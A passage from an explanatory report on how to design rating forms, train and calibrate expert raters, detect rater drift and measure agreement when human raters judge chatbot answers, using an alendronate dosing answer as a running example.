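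Workers who admitted it finished 21.9% faster than the others. With a fixed payment per summary, that would raise their hourly earnings by 28%.

These data are from about 2023, and chatbots can now read images, so the image is probably less of an obstacle. Rating may be harder to police than summarising, because a score out of 5 leaves no text to analyse. There is less evidence about experts, but Mercor's spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI. This confirms that the problem extends to specialist work, but it doesn't show how common it is.

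If a pharmacist pastes the alendronate answer into a chatbot that makes the same mistake about breakfast, the programme pays for an expert's judgement but gets the chatbot's error. Two pharmacists who do this may agree with each other, which makes the rating look more reliable. In the Prolific study, the summaries that the classifier attributed to language models were more alike than those it attributed to people.

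One safeguard is to run the qualifying test through several leading chatbots before using it, and keep some of the errors they all miss. An applicant who merely passes on a chatbot's verdict will then miss those errors too. However, newer models may soon catch them. Dagens PS reports that the mathematician Bogdan Grechuk writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then gets an answer from the latest version of ChatGPT within half an hour. Coordinators would therefore have to repeat the check whenever a new model comes out, and replace any errors it catches.

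## What the rating form asks

A pharmacist who has passed a qualifying test still needs a place on the rating form to record the breakfast error. If the form has only a box for a score out of 5, she may take off two points, and the developer will not learn that one sentence of the alendronate answer was dangerous.

The table applies four common form designs to that answer. A preference rating compares two answers, so suppose a second, shorter answer correctly says to take the tablet half an hour before breakfast but leaves out the advice to stay upright.

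| Design | What the rater does | Possible result | How a fluent error escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Reads the answer and gives it a number | 3 out of 5 | Four good sentences outweigh it, or the score drops with no reason given |
| Preference | Chooses the better of two answers | Shorter answer preferred | Both answers contain it, or the answer with the error wins on other grounds |
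| Sentence or claim marking | Gives a verdict on each sentence or claim | Sentence 4 false, the rest true | The rater believes the sentence or never sees it because the form covers only a sample |
| Yes-or-no rubric | Checks the answer against a list of criteria | 3 of 5 criteria met | No criterion covers it |

### Overall scores

If the pharmacist gives the answer 3 and a lay rater gives it 5, the average is 4. Two raters who both found the answer sound but slightly dull would also average 4, so the average doesn't show whether a rater caught a serious error.

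Changing the scale does not help when a rater misses an error, because that rater will give the top mark on any scale. The scale may still affect how consistently people score. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when scores differ in value, even if the scores rank the items in the same order. Agreement between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

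The students' own scores were very reliable on every scale (0.94 to 0.96), but those figures are for the average of all 12. Few programmes can afford 12 raters per answer. If R is the reliability of an average of k raters, then

reliability of one rater = R ÷ (k − (k − 1) × R)

which gives about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single student on the three scales. Going from one rater to 12 therefore improves reliability far more than changing the scale does.

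The experiment varied the range of the scale. Raters could use fractions throughout, giving 3.5 out of 5 as easily as 7 out of 10, so the results don't show whether a form with five boxes works better than one with ten. The best range also depended on the task. On open-ended chat questions, agreement between people and models was highest on the 0–10 scale, though each task had only 25 items. The 0–5 scale is a reasonable default, but the study did not measure whether raters found more errors with it.

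### Preferences

Preferences, the usual training data for reward models, can favour the less accurate answer. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three annotators chose between pairs of long answers, built so that one was probably less factual than the other. Excluding ties, they preferred the more factual answer 76.83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nearly a quarter of their choices would therefore have trained a reward model to favour the less factual answer.

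Even a correct choice does not show how good the preferred answer is. A rater might rightly prefer the alendronate answer to one that gives the wrong dose, and it would then enter the training data as the better answer with its breakfast advice uncorrected. Two answers sampled from the same model may also share a mistake, so comparing them would not draw the rater's attention to it.

Asking raters for their reasons before they choose an answer preserves some of the lost information. In the form for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlight passages they like or dislike in both answers and say why before choosing between them. They can like a passage's content while disliking its style. A lay rater might still highlight the breakfast sentence as a helpful detail, but a pharmacist who reviewed the highlights would see at once where the rater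 had gone wrong.

### Marking sentences, claims or passages

When the form lists each sentence separately, the rater has to judge "Take it with breakfast" on its own and cannot let it pass as part of a good answer. But a sentence can contain more than one claim. The fourth sentence gives an instruction and a reason for it, and the whole answer contains about ten claims in five sentences. Judging each claim separately is more precise but takes more of the expert's time.

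Some forms let raters highlight any passage they think is wrong. This shows the developer exactly what each rater objected to, but raters often highlight different things. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the overlap between different people's marks reached an F1 of at most 0.51. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same summaries. On one set, they made 176 and 154 marks, and the F1 was 0.34 even when any overlap counted as a match. This means that most of the time, one person marked something the other had left unmarked, so they weren't just disagreeing about where an error began and ended.

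In *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) attribute such disagreement mainly to the ambiguity of language, not to poor raters. This explanation is plausible for style and shades of meaning, but weaker for factual errors, because a rater who accepts the breakfast advice has missed a mistake.

Raters can't highlight content that is missing from a text. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a study of translation ratings, adds the word "MISSING" to the text, and raters mark it when content has been left out. A form for chatbot answers could instead end with a box for anything the answer should have included.

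### Yes-or-no criteria

A pharmacist might write this rubric for the question about alendronate.

| Criterion | Met by the answer? |
|---|---|
| Gives the dose as 70 mg once a week | Yes |
| Says to take the tablet on an empty stomach, at least half an hour before food | No |
| Says to swallow it with plain water | Yes |
| Says to stay upright for at least 30 minutes | Yes |
| Says who should not take it, such as people who cannot sit or stand upright | No |

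A lay rater could fill in this table correctly because the pharmacist has already supplied the knowledge. The rubric's last row also records a missing warning, which a rater marking sentences could easily overlook. Physicians contributed their expertise in the same way by writing criteria for HealthBench and *ClinConsensus*.

The weakness is that somebody has to foresee the error. Suppose the answer also told patients who miss a week to take two tablets the next time. The usual instructions warn against taking two on the same day, but the answer would still meet three of the five criteria. The pharmacist could add a sixth criterion, "contains no other false or harmful statement", but the programme would need an expert to apply it. A plain count also treats the water and the empty stomach as equally important, so an answer can meet most of the criteria and still be unsafe.

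None of the studies discussed here compared a rubric with sentence marking on the same answers, so it is unclear which finds more errors. Using a rubric for foreseeable errors and omissions, and sentence marking for other errors, would cover the main gap in each method.

### Scoring with Multidimensional Quality Metrics

Translation researchers have a well-developed method for turning marked passages into a score, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The rater highlights each wrong passage, chooses a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and grades its severity. Each severity has a weight, and categories can have weights too if some matter more than others. The score is then

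penalty = sum of (severity weight × category weight) over all errors

score = 100 × (1 − penalty ÷ number of words)

Lommel and colleagues describe default weights of 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A minor error has a limited effect on how useful the text is. A major error seriously affects whether readers can understand, trust or use it. A critical error makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or could cause serious physical, financial or reputational harm. Raters can also record neutral remarks, which don't affect the score.

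The alendronate answer has 66 words. A pharmacist would highlight the breakfast advice and probably grade it critical, because the patient would get almost no treatment. With a category weight of 1, the score is

100 × (1 − 25 ÷ 66) ≈ 62

The answer scores 92 if a rater grades the same error as major, and 100 if the rater misses it. If three people rate the answer and only one marks the error as critical, the average penalty is 8.3 points and the score is 87. Averaging therefore makes an answer look fairly good even when one rater has found a dangerous mistake.

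Published weights differ considerably. Freitag and colleagues, who had professional translators mark individual errors with MQM, report an earlier recommendation of 1, 10 and 100. According to the Directorate-General for Translation's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), the European Parliament's translators use 50, 150 and 1,500. The table rescales the weights so that a minor error has a weight of 1.

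| Scheme | Minor | Major | Critical | Major errors equal to one critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier MQM recommendation | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Current MQM default | 1 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| European Parliament | 1 | 3 | 30 | 10 |

*LQM* (2026), a recent variant for machine translation, keeps the current default weights and replaces any negative score with zero.

Researchers have tested weights by checking whether they give stable rankings. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 as the best balance between keeping rankings stable and telling systems apart. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared four sets of weights on resampled data. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 gave the most stable rankings, but the correlation was only 0.27, compared with about 0.05 for the other sets. Neither test measured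 harm, so an organisation that knows roughly how much different errors harm its users has a better basis for choosing weights than either result provides.

Freitag and colleagues left out the critical grade because its meaning depends so much on context. They kept a 25-point penalty for passages so garbled that a rater can't identify the individual errors. Their heaviest penalty therefore falls on visible errors, while a fluent mistranslation loses at most 5 points. This scoring may suit a comparison of news translations, but a programme that rates medical answers should reserve its heaviest penalty for errors that could hurt someone.

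Another problem with dividing by length is that the result depends on how many answers are rated. Suppose the breakfast advice is the only error in 20 answers of 66 words each. The model loses 18.9 points per 1,000 words if the error is graded critical and 3.8 if it is graded major. In an example by Lommel and colleagues, a text passes if it loses no more than ten points per 1,000 words, so the model would fail with the critical grade and pass with the major one. With 40 answers and no other errors, it would lose only 9.5 points per 1,000 words even with the critical grade, and would pass.

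Many translation buyers avoid this by failing any text with a critical error. The rule works for a single document but not for a sample of chatbot answers, because the result depends on the sample size. If one answer in 100 contains a critical error, a model has an 82% chance of passing with a sample of 20 answers, but only a 5% chance with 300. It is better to report the share of answers with a critical error separately from the score.

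A programme also has to replace MQM's error categories. In MQM, "accuracy" means that the translation matches the original, so a perfect translation of a leaflet containing the breakfast error would lose no points. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), models wrote texts from structured data, and annotators chose between "Incorrect Fact", "Not Checkable", "Misleading" and "Other". These categories suit chatbot answers better, though the list would need one for omissions.

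Experts do not need to spend much time on surface errors. Freitag and colleagues studied English-to-German translations, in which punctuation accounted for 20% of the marked errors, but only 0.2% of the punctuation errors were major. Ranking the systems by accuracy errors alone gave almost the same order as ranking them by the full score.

### Whole answers or single sentences

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared whole-answer and sentence-level rating forms on the same medical answers. It used 100 questions from users of a health app, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the answers, with three rating each one. On the whole-answer form, they recorded how far they agreed that the answer was correct, addressed the question and communicated risks. On the sentence-level form, they made the same three judgements about each of up to six randomly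 chosen sentences per answer, with the rest of the answer in view.

For the sentence form, the researchers compared the physicians' ratings of each sentence and also combined those ratings into one verdict per answer. An answer failed on correctness if any sentence was wrong, and passed on relevance or risks if at least one sentence was good enough. The table shows agreement between physicians, measured with a version of kappa.

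| Judgement | Whole answer | Sentences, two ways of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Only correctness clearly benefited from sentence marking. A physician can usually judge from the sentence alone whether "Take it with breakfast" is true, but relevance depends on the whole answer. The opening sentence of the alendronate answer does not say how to take the tablet, so one rater may call it irrelevant and another a sensible introduction. To judge whether an answer communicates risks, raters have to think of what it leaves out, and neither form helped them much with that.

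Higher agreement does not mean the physicians found more errors. On the sentence form, average correctness scores were between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1, but the study had no set of known errors to measure recall against. When the physicians rated six answers again at the end, they repeated their correctness judgements 97% of the time on the whole-answer form and 86% on the sentence form, though six answers are too few to be conclusive.

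The form also changed which answers scored highest. On the whole-answer form, the human physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness, below GPT-4 (0.92) and Llama (0.93). On the sentence form, they scored 0.99, above both models. The physicians' answers were also the shortest. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook the length and polish of the models' answers for correctness, and that judging one sentence at a time reduced this bias. Raters may instead have marked short answers down for what they left out, which they could not do on the sentence form. If so, the sentence form missed a real weakness. Testing both forms on answers with known errors and omissions would show which explanation is right.

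### Marking only some of the sentences

The physicians took an average of 460 seconds per answer to mark sentences and 239 seconds to fill in the whole-answer form. To see whether they could save time, Bologna and colleagues recalculated the scores from only three of the six sentences. These scores correlated above 0.8 with the scores from all six, and marking three sentences would take about as long as rating the whole answer.

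The main reason is that nearly every sentence was correct, so most got the same rating and any three gave much the same average as all six. The comparison also makes the shortcut look better than it is, because the three sentences were among the six. Even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated, the average of three would correlate at about 0.71 with the average of all six.

A sample can give a good estimate of a model's average quality, but it is poor for checking a particular answer. If a pharmacist marks three of the five sentences in the alendronate answer, there is a 40% chance that the breakfast sentence is not among them. Sampling also weakens the rule that one wrong sentence fails the answer. If each faulty answer has one wrong sentence out of six, a rater who marks three sentences per answer will miss half of the faulty answers on average, however good the rater is.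 Raters should mark every sentence when somebody will act on the answer, and a programme should report errors per sentence when they mark only a sample.

### Safeguards for any form

Any rating form design can include details that make fluent errors harder to miss. Researchers have tested few of these details separately, so the case for them rests mostly on the mistakes raters are known to make.

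The form should ask about correctness before style, preferably on a separate screen, to limit the influence of overall impressions that Hosking and colleagues observed. A separate question is not enough, since Wu and Aji's crowd workers did badly even when asked about accuracy alone. None of the studies discussed here compared forms that ask about correctness first with forms that ask about it last.

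Many forms require an explanation only when the rater marks something as wrong, which makes "correct" the quickest choice. Asking for a source with every verdict removes that advantage. The lay rater who looked up the dose of alendronate would then have to look up the advice about food as well. At three minutes per sentence, the five-sentence answer would take 15 minutes to rate. A programme could instead require sources only for claims that could cause serious harm, such as doses and interactions. Somebody also has to open a few of the sources, since the crowd workers in the study by Nahum and colleagues often copied the explanations they had to give.

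Raters also need a way to say that they cannot judge a claim. Without one, a physician who does not know whether food affects alendronate may choose the middle of the scale, which could count as mild criticism in the average. Bologna and colleagues, for example, offered "Neutral" as the midpoint and counted it as 0, between +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. The "Not Checkable" category in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* is useful, but it does not serve the same purpose. A claim that nobody can check is a fault in the answer, whereas a claim outside one rater's field should go to another rater. Coordinators should also watch how often each rater uses the "cannot judge" option, because it is an easy way to skip hard items.

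The form should define severity grades by what could happen to the reader, with examples from the subject. For alendronate, "critical" might mean that a patient could be injured or go untreated. Raters should record their confidence in a separate field. Otherwise, a pharmacist who is only fairly sure that the breakfast advice is wrong may compromise by grading it minor, which reduces the penalty from 25 points to 1. Some evidence suggests that severity provides most of the useful information, since Freitag and colleagues got almost the same ranking of systems from major errors alone as from all errors.

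Hiding which model wrote an answer prevents raters from favouring one they like or expect to do well. Freitag and colleagues removed the system names and showed each translator the outputs in a different random order, but did not test whether this changed the ratings. Hiding that a machine wrote the answer is harder and has less support. In the experiment by Goulas and colleagues, the AI label made no clear difference to lenient scores, which are closer to approving a wrong answer.

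Finally, raters need enough time to do what the form requires. The physicians who marked six sentences in 460 seconds had about 77 seconds to make three judgements on each. They could use what they already knew, but they probably seldom had time to look anything up. Guidelines for MQM recommend sittings of about 30 minutes, which is enough for two answers the length of the alendronate example if the rater has to find a source for every sentence.

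## Training raters and keeping them consistent

Two pharmacists who both notice the breakfast error may still grade it differently. One grades it critical because the patient would go almost untreated, and the other grades it major because nobody would be poisoned. With the default MQM weights from the previous section, the answer scores 62 if the error is critical and 92 if it is major. Training should remove such differences before live rating begins, and later checks should show whether they come back.

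A full training sequence has seven steps.

1. Coordinators draft a guideline that defines each verdict and severity grade.
2. They add worked examples, including fluent errors.
3. Raters judge a shared set of answers independently.
4. Raters compare their judgements and discuss the differences.
5. Coordinators revise the guideline.
6. Raters judge a second set independently.
7. Live work begins, with control items mixed in.

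Steps 3 to 5 make up a calibration round. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) recommend much the same order in *Thomson*, a technical report on a language model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work. They insist that raters judge the items alone before any discussion. Once a rater has heard a colleague's opinion, her judgement no longer tests whether the guideline was clear. They also advise naming a neutral expert in advance to decide deadlocks, so that the more persistent rater does not win by default. They call skipping the calibration round the most common cause of low agreement, though they give no figures for agreement with and without one.

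Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained physicians to rate answers for *LLMEval-Med*, a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,996 questions. Each physician received a manual with the aims of the study, a definition of each quality to rate and the scoring criteria, and the project coordinator went through it with them in an online session. The physicians then rated a sample of answers alone, met to resolve their differences and helped to refine the guidelines. Zhang and colleagues write that this made the ratings much less subjective, but they report no agreement figures from before or after. They also describe no second independent round, which a coordinator would need to tell whether raters now apply the guidelines alike or merely agreed with each other in the meeting.

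### The guideline and its examples

A careful reader could find faults in many guidelines before any expert sees them. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of published guidelines for human evaluation that found at least one of eight recurring weaknesses in 77% of them. These weaknesses include ambiguous definitions, unclear scales, missing edge cases and unwarranted assumptions about what raters already know. For example, the instruction "Mark the error as major if it could mislead the patient" defines "major" ambiguously, since any false statement could mislead somebody.

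Chen and colleagues use a language model to write the first draft, revise it by hand against the eight weaknesses, and then use a model to check for any that remain. This costs much less than paying several pharmacists for an hour. But a model that treats the breakfast advice as correct is unlikely to list it as an edge case, so subject experts should still supply the fluent errors.

Raters need examples of what to ignore as well as what to flag. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) asked people to find critical failures in instructions written by language models, defined as flaws serious enough to stop the reader from reaching the goal. In early pilots, many raters either flagged every difference from a reference version or overlooked indisputable failures because the text read smoothly. In one example of a failure, the instructions said to cut a board into five equal pieces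 and later to put the largest piece on top. The researchers then added more examples of both critical failures and harmless differences, such as a different gift message in instructions for making a clay pot as a gift.

A pharmacist could prepare similar examples for answers about alendronate.

| Content of the answer | Reference judgement | Explanation for raters |
|---|---|---|
| Says to take the tablet with breakfast | False, critical | Food keeps almost all of the drug from reaching the blood |
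| Says to stay upright for 30 minutes | Correct | It sounds fussy, but it protects the gullet |
| Gives the wrong year for the drug's approval | False, minor | The date does not affect how anyone takes it |
| Gives correct instructions but no warning for people who cannot sit upright | Omission, critical | The tablet could injure them |

Raters learn most from the explanations. A rater who knows why the breakfast sentence is false may also question an answer that recommends a glass of milk, while one who knows only that it is false will just recognise the same sentence again.

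### Choosing the shared set

Zhang and colleagues had physicians practise on a representative sample, whereas Chen and colleagues recommend a varied batch with many edge cases. The varied batch is better when errors are rare. If 2% of a model's answers contain a fluent error, a random batch of 30 answers has a 55% chance of containing none. Raters would then agree that every answer was acceptable and have nothing to discuss.

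Agreement on a difficult batch does not estimate agreement in ordinary work, because raters may agree less on harder cases. The coordinator should therefore use the batch to find problems in the guideline, and measure agreement in live work separately on a random sample.

The second round should use new answers, since raters can remember what the group decided about the old ones. But if the new answers are easier, agreement will rise even when nobody has learned anything. The programme can control for this by preparing two sets of answers and splitting the raters in half. One half starts with set A and the other with set B, and they swap after the discussion. Comparing the two halves' average agreement before the discussion with their average afterwards cancels out the difference in difficulty.

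### Measured effects of training

Few studies report agreement both before and after training. Chang and colleagues do, and so does *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which examines why small language models fail at tasks such as programming. The study used maps of how strongly each part of the input pushed the model towards its mistake. Two annotators sorted the failures by whether the maps explained them, then sorted the explained ones by pattern, such as the model giving too little weight to a relevant word. Between rounds, they discussed their differences and aligned their definitions.

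| Judgement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues: whether instructions contain a critical failure | alpha 0.273 | alpha 0.593 |
| Tan and colleagues: whether the maps explain a programming failure | 47.4% agreement (19 cases) | 88.2% agreement (34 cases) |
| Tan and colleagues: pattern of a programming failure | 58.3% agreement (12 cases) | 83.3% agreement (24 cases) |

The rise in Chang's alpha cannot be credited to training alone, because for the final round the researchers gave applicants a short qualification test and kept the three who understood the task best. They had also left out instructions that required specialist knowledge, and their raters were crowd workers from Prolific. Giving the new material to a random half of the pilot raters would have separated the effects of training and selection.

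Even the final raters often disagreed about where the instructions went wrong. When Chang and colleagues required agreement on the place of the first failure, alpha was only 0.307. Two raters can both reject the alendronate answer, one because of breakfast and the other because she wrongly doubts the advice to stay upright. The developer still does not know which sentence to correct. Raters in a calibration discussion should therefore compare the sentences they marked and their reasons, even when their verdicts agree.

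On programming failures, Tan's annotators agreed on 7 of 12 patterns (58%) before the discussion and 20 of 24 (83%) after it. If discussion made no difference, a rise at least this large would still occur about 11% of the time. Their agreement on patterns before the discussion was lower on a test of following instructions (38.9%) and on mathematics (40.0%), but it was not measured again on either. Comparing those figures with the 83% would mix different kinds of failure.

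The evidence is stronger for the simpler judgement of whether the maps explained a failure. Annotators agreed on 9 of 19 cases in the first batch and 30 of 34 in the second. The second batch apparently contained new cases, because the two batches add up to the study's 53 usable programming failures, so the annotators were probably applying what they had agreed rather than repeating decisions they remembered. Neither judgement had a known correct answer, so the figures don't measure accuracy.

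### Gains against an expert standard

In *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) compared raters with experts and with each other. Seven clinical psychology trainees judged chatbots' replies to people seeking mental-health support. They rated 20 attributes, such as how directive a reply was and whether its empathy fitted what the person had said. Three experts wrote the manual and set the reference judgements. The trainees rated one set of replies alone, attended a workshop about their disagreements, and then rated a different set alone.

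For each rater and round, the researchers calculated

match rate = 100 × judgements that match the experts' ÷ judgements made

gain = match rate in round 2 − match rate in round 1

Calculating the gain separately for each rater matters because the researchers excluded one trainee after the quality checks. Suppose six raters match the experts 78% of the time and a seventh matches them 50% of the time. Their average is 74%, and dropping the seventh raises it to 78% even though no one has improved. Comparing the same people in both rounds avoids this mistake.

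The six trainees who stayed matched the experts on 78.8% of judgements. For six of the 20 attributes, Badawi and colleagues counted certain neighbouring grades as a match, so exact agreement was probably lower. The experts' judgements are also a weaker standard here than in pharmacy, because no measurement can establish how directive a reply is, whereas a trial can measure how much alendronate reaches the blood when taken after breakfast.

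In the study, writing the manual and calibrating the experts took 40 hours and cost $2,500. Introducing the trainees to the task and running the workshops took another 15 hours and cost $1,500. The main rating work took 163 hours and cost $6,528. Preparation made up 38% of the total cost, though a longer programme could spread the cost of the manual over more ratings.

Very short training may do little to help raters. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark and colleagues asked crowd workers whether a person or GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had written a text. Untrained workers did no better than guessing. The researchers then tried training workers with detailed instructions, annotated examples and pairs of texts to compare, but the best result was about 55% accuracy, with no significant improvement across stories, news articles and recipes. Recognising machine-written text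 is a different task from finding errors in it, and GPT-3 is long out of date. But raters face a similar difficulty with fluent errors, because practice in studying the wording will not help when the wording gives no sign of the mistake.

### Frame-of-reference training

Personnel psychologists have studied rater training for decades, because managers who appraise employees also apply different standards. One method, frame-of-reference training, gives raters a common standard that experts set in advance. A trainer explains each quality they will rate and describes the behaviour that deserves each grade. Trainees then grade practice cases, usually written or filmed examples of people at work. Finally, the trainer reveals the experts' grades and explains why they differ from the trainees'.

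An older approach warned raters about suspicious patterns, such as giving everyone high marks. Bernardin and Pence (1980) found that such training reduced the patterns but also made the ratings less accurate. Raters learned to spread out their marks without learning who deserved which one. Similarly, telling pharmacists to "be more critical" could lead them to flag more correct statements without getting better at detecting false ones.

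Frame-of-reference training has a better record. In a 1994 meta-analysis, Woehr and Huffcutt estimated that it improved accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. Roch and colleagues put the average at 0.50 in a 2012 update. If accuracy follows a normal distribution, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters with a gain of 0.50, and about 80% with a gain of 0.83.

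These gains may not carry over in full to expert rater programmes. Many of the experiments used students who graded prepared examples soon after training, so they provide little evidence about professionals several months into a job. This research measures accuracy as closeness to the experts' grades, but a programme also needs to know how many errors raters overlook. The method seems well suited to severity grades. A pharmacist can learn within an hour that the programme treats a useless dose as critical, but an hour of grading practice will not teach a lay rater enough pharmacology to recognise a useless dose.

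### When raters agree on a mistake

The main objection to calibrating raters by discussion is that they may come to agree on a mistake. Suppose two pharmacists judge 100 statements, of which ten wrongly say that patients may take alendronate with food and ten wrongly say that they may take it with black coffee, which cuts the amount of the drug that reaches the blood by more than half. Both pharmacists flag all the statements about food, only pharmacist A flags those about coffee, and neither flags a correct statement. The table shows what can happen after they discuss the statements about coffee.

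| | Agreement | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 90% | 75% |
| B accepts A's view | 100% | 100% |
| A accepts B's view | 100% | 50% |

The raters agree perfectly in both of the last two rows, but in one of them they miss half the errors. That outcome is quite possible if B is more senior or argues better. The coordinator may then add "black coffee is acceptable" to the guideline, and every new rater will learn the mistake.

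Discussion probably improves accuracy when one rater can show the other the error. The experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues had both texts in front of them, so an expert who found a contradiction could point to it. But raters cannot tell from an answer alone whether coffee interferes with alendronate, and a rater who relies on memory has no evidence to show the others. For such disputes, the group should look up an authoritative source before it changes the guideline, and leave the question open if it finds none.

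The objection also applies to Chen and colleagues' advice to treat raters' reconciled judgements as correct. If two pharmacists have wrongly agreed that coffee is harmless, a model grader tested against their judgements will lose marks for correctly disagreeing.

A programme can detect mistakes that its raters share by using control items whose correct judgements come from experts outside the calibration group. It should report recall and precision on these items beside every agreement figure. A developer who saw only 95% agreement could assume that the raters were accurate, even if their recall was 50% and they missed half of the errors.

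Control items need careful checking. Zhang and colleagues asked ten licensed physicians to check samples of medical datasets. The physicians accepted 86% of the items from *LLMEval-Med* as factually correct, and between 70% and 78% of those from three other benchmarks. The researchers attribute part of the shortfall to real ambiguity in medicine. For another test, they kept only entries that every physician had accepted. A programme could apply the same rule to its control items and require a source for each one. This would remove doubtful cases, however, so raters would probably do better on control items than on live answers.

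### Drift and the checks that reveal it

Raters can also drift after training, meaning that their standards or attention gradually change. Congdon and McQueen (2000) found that trained markers of school writing tests became stricter or more lenient within a marking period of days. Raters have more time to drift in a programme that lasts for months.

Raters may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A pharmacist faces a similar change when she moves from a calibration set full of errors to live answers, of which two in 100 are wrong. The size of the effect may differ because checking facts is not visual search, but there is little reason to expect recall on live answers to be as high as in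 training.

Drift can look like progress. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers contain an error and that raters find 80% of them, without false alarms. They report an error rate of 4%. If their recall falls to 40% over the next six months, they will report 2%, and the developer may conclude that the model has improved. Control items make it possible to correct the figure, since

estimated error rate = reported error rate ÷ recall on control items

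which gives 5% in both cases. The estimate assumes that raters find real errors as often as control errors. The programme should therefore make control items from errors in real answers, in about the same mix of kinds as the live work, and present them in the usual format. It should also replace them regularly, because raters may recognise an answer or warn one another about it.

Detecting drift in one rater takes many control errors. Suppose a pharmacist's recall falls from 80% to 60%, and the coordinator investigates anyone who finds 12 or fewer of 20 control errors. This rule would flag a pharmacist with 80% recall only 3% of the time, but a pharmacist whose recall had fallen to 60% would be missed 42% of the time. With 60 control errors and a threshold of 42, the chances of a false alarm and of missing the decline are each about 4%. At ten control errors per rater a month, one rater needs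 six months to reach 60, while a panel of six reaches it in a month. The panel's combined result can quickly show that standards have slipped across the group, but it can't identify which raters need help.

A coordinator can detect changes in a rater's standards without a reference judgement by repeating items. For example, the coordinator gives a pharmacist an answer she rated long enough ago to have forgotten her verdict, then compares the two ratings. If she graded an error critical in January and the same error major in June, either the January or the June scores need correcting. Measuring agreement between raters would not reveal this change if her colleagues had become more lenient at the same rate.

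A changed judgement is sometimes an improvement, as when a paediatrician stops approving the old advice on peanuts. Coordinators should therefore look at the reasons for each change and update the control items when professional advice changes, so that the programme doesn't mark its best-informed raters as unreliable.

When a check confirms harmful drift, retraining the rater corrects only future ratings. Earlier ones may already be part of a model comparison or a training set. Frequent checks limit this damage because the coordinator has to review only the answers rated since the last good result. With monthly checks, that may be a few hundred answers per person, while a programme that checks once a year may have to discard most of the year's work.

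## Measuring agreement when errors are rare

In an invented example, two pharmacists check the same 1,000 sections of chatbot answers about medicines, where each section is a sentence or two long. Each pharmacist flags 60 sections as wrong, but they have only 15 of those in common. Depending on the formula, a coordinator could report their agreement as 0.20 or 0.90, where 1 means perfect agreement.

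| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| A passes | 45 | 895 | 940 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

### The formulas and their assumptions about chance

Percent agreement (p_o, for "observed") is the share of sections on which the raters give the same verdict. Here it is (15 + 895) ÷ 1,000, or 91%. It does not correct for agreement by chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* warns that shared negative verdicts dominate this figure when the condition is rare. In the example, they make up 895 of the 910 agreements.

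Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, p_e:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Kappa calculates chance agreement by assuming that each rater flags sections at random, at their own usual rate. Two raters who each flag 6% of sections at random would both flag 0.36% of them and both pass 88.36%, so chance agreement (p_e) is 88.72%. Kappa is then (0.91 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872), or 0.20. The pharmacists' 91% agreement is therefore about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

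Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreements:

alpha = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, 9% here. D_e is the disagreement we would expect if we shuffled all 2,000 verdicts and paired them again, about 11.3%. Alpha is therefore also 0.20. The shuffling assumes that all raters flag at the same rate. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* describes the same assumption in an older coefficient, Scott's pi, whereas Cohen's kappa gives each rater their own rate. Alpha also works with more than two raters, missing ratings and severity grades. With severity grades, it can treat a disagreement between minor and critical as larger than one between major and critical.

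The prevalence-adjusted kappa, often abbreviated PABAK, depends only on percent agreement:

prevalence-adjusted kappa = 2 × p_o − 1

This gives 0.82. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) explains that the measure assumes both verdicts are equally common and neither rater leans towards one. The measure therefore sets chance agreement at 50%, however rare errors are. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice from language models, gives the general formula for k categories, (k × p_o − 1) ÷ (k − 1). If the rating form offered four grades instead of two verdicts, the same 91% would give 0.88, even if the raters never used two of the grades.

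Gwet's AC1 has the same form as Cohen's kappa but a different chance term. For two verdicts it is

p_e = 2 × q × (1 − q)

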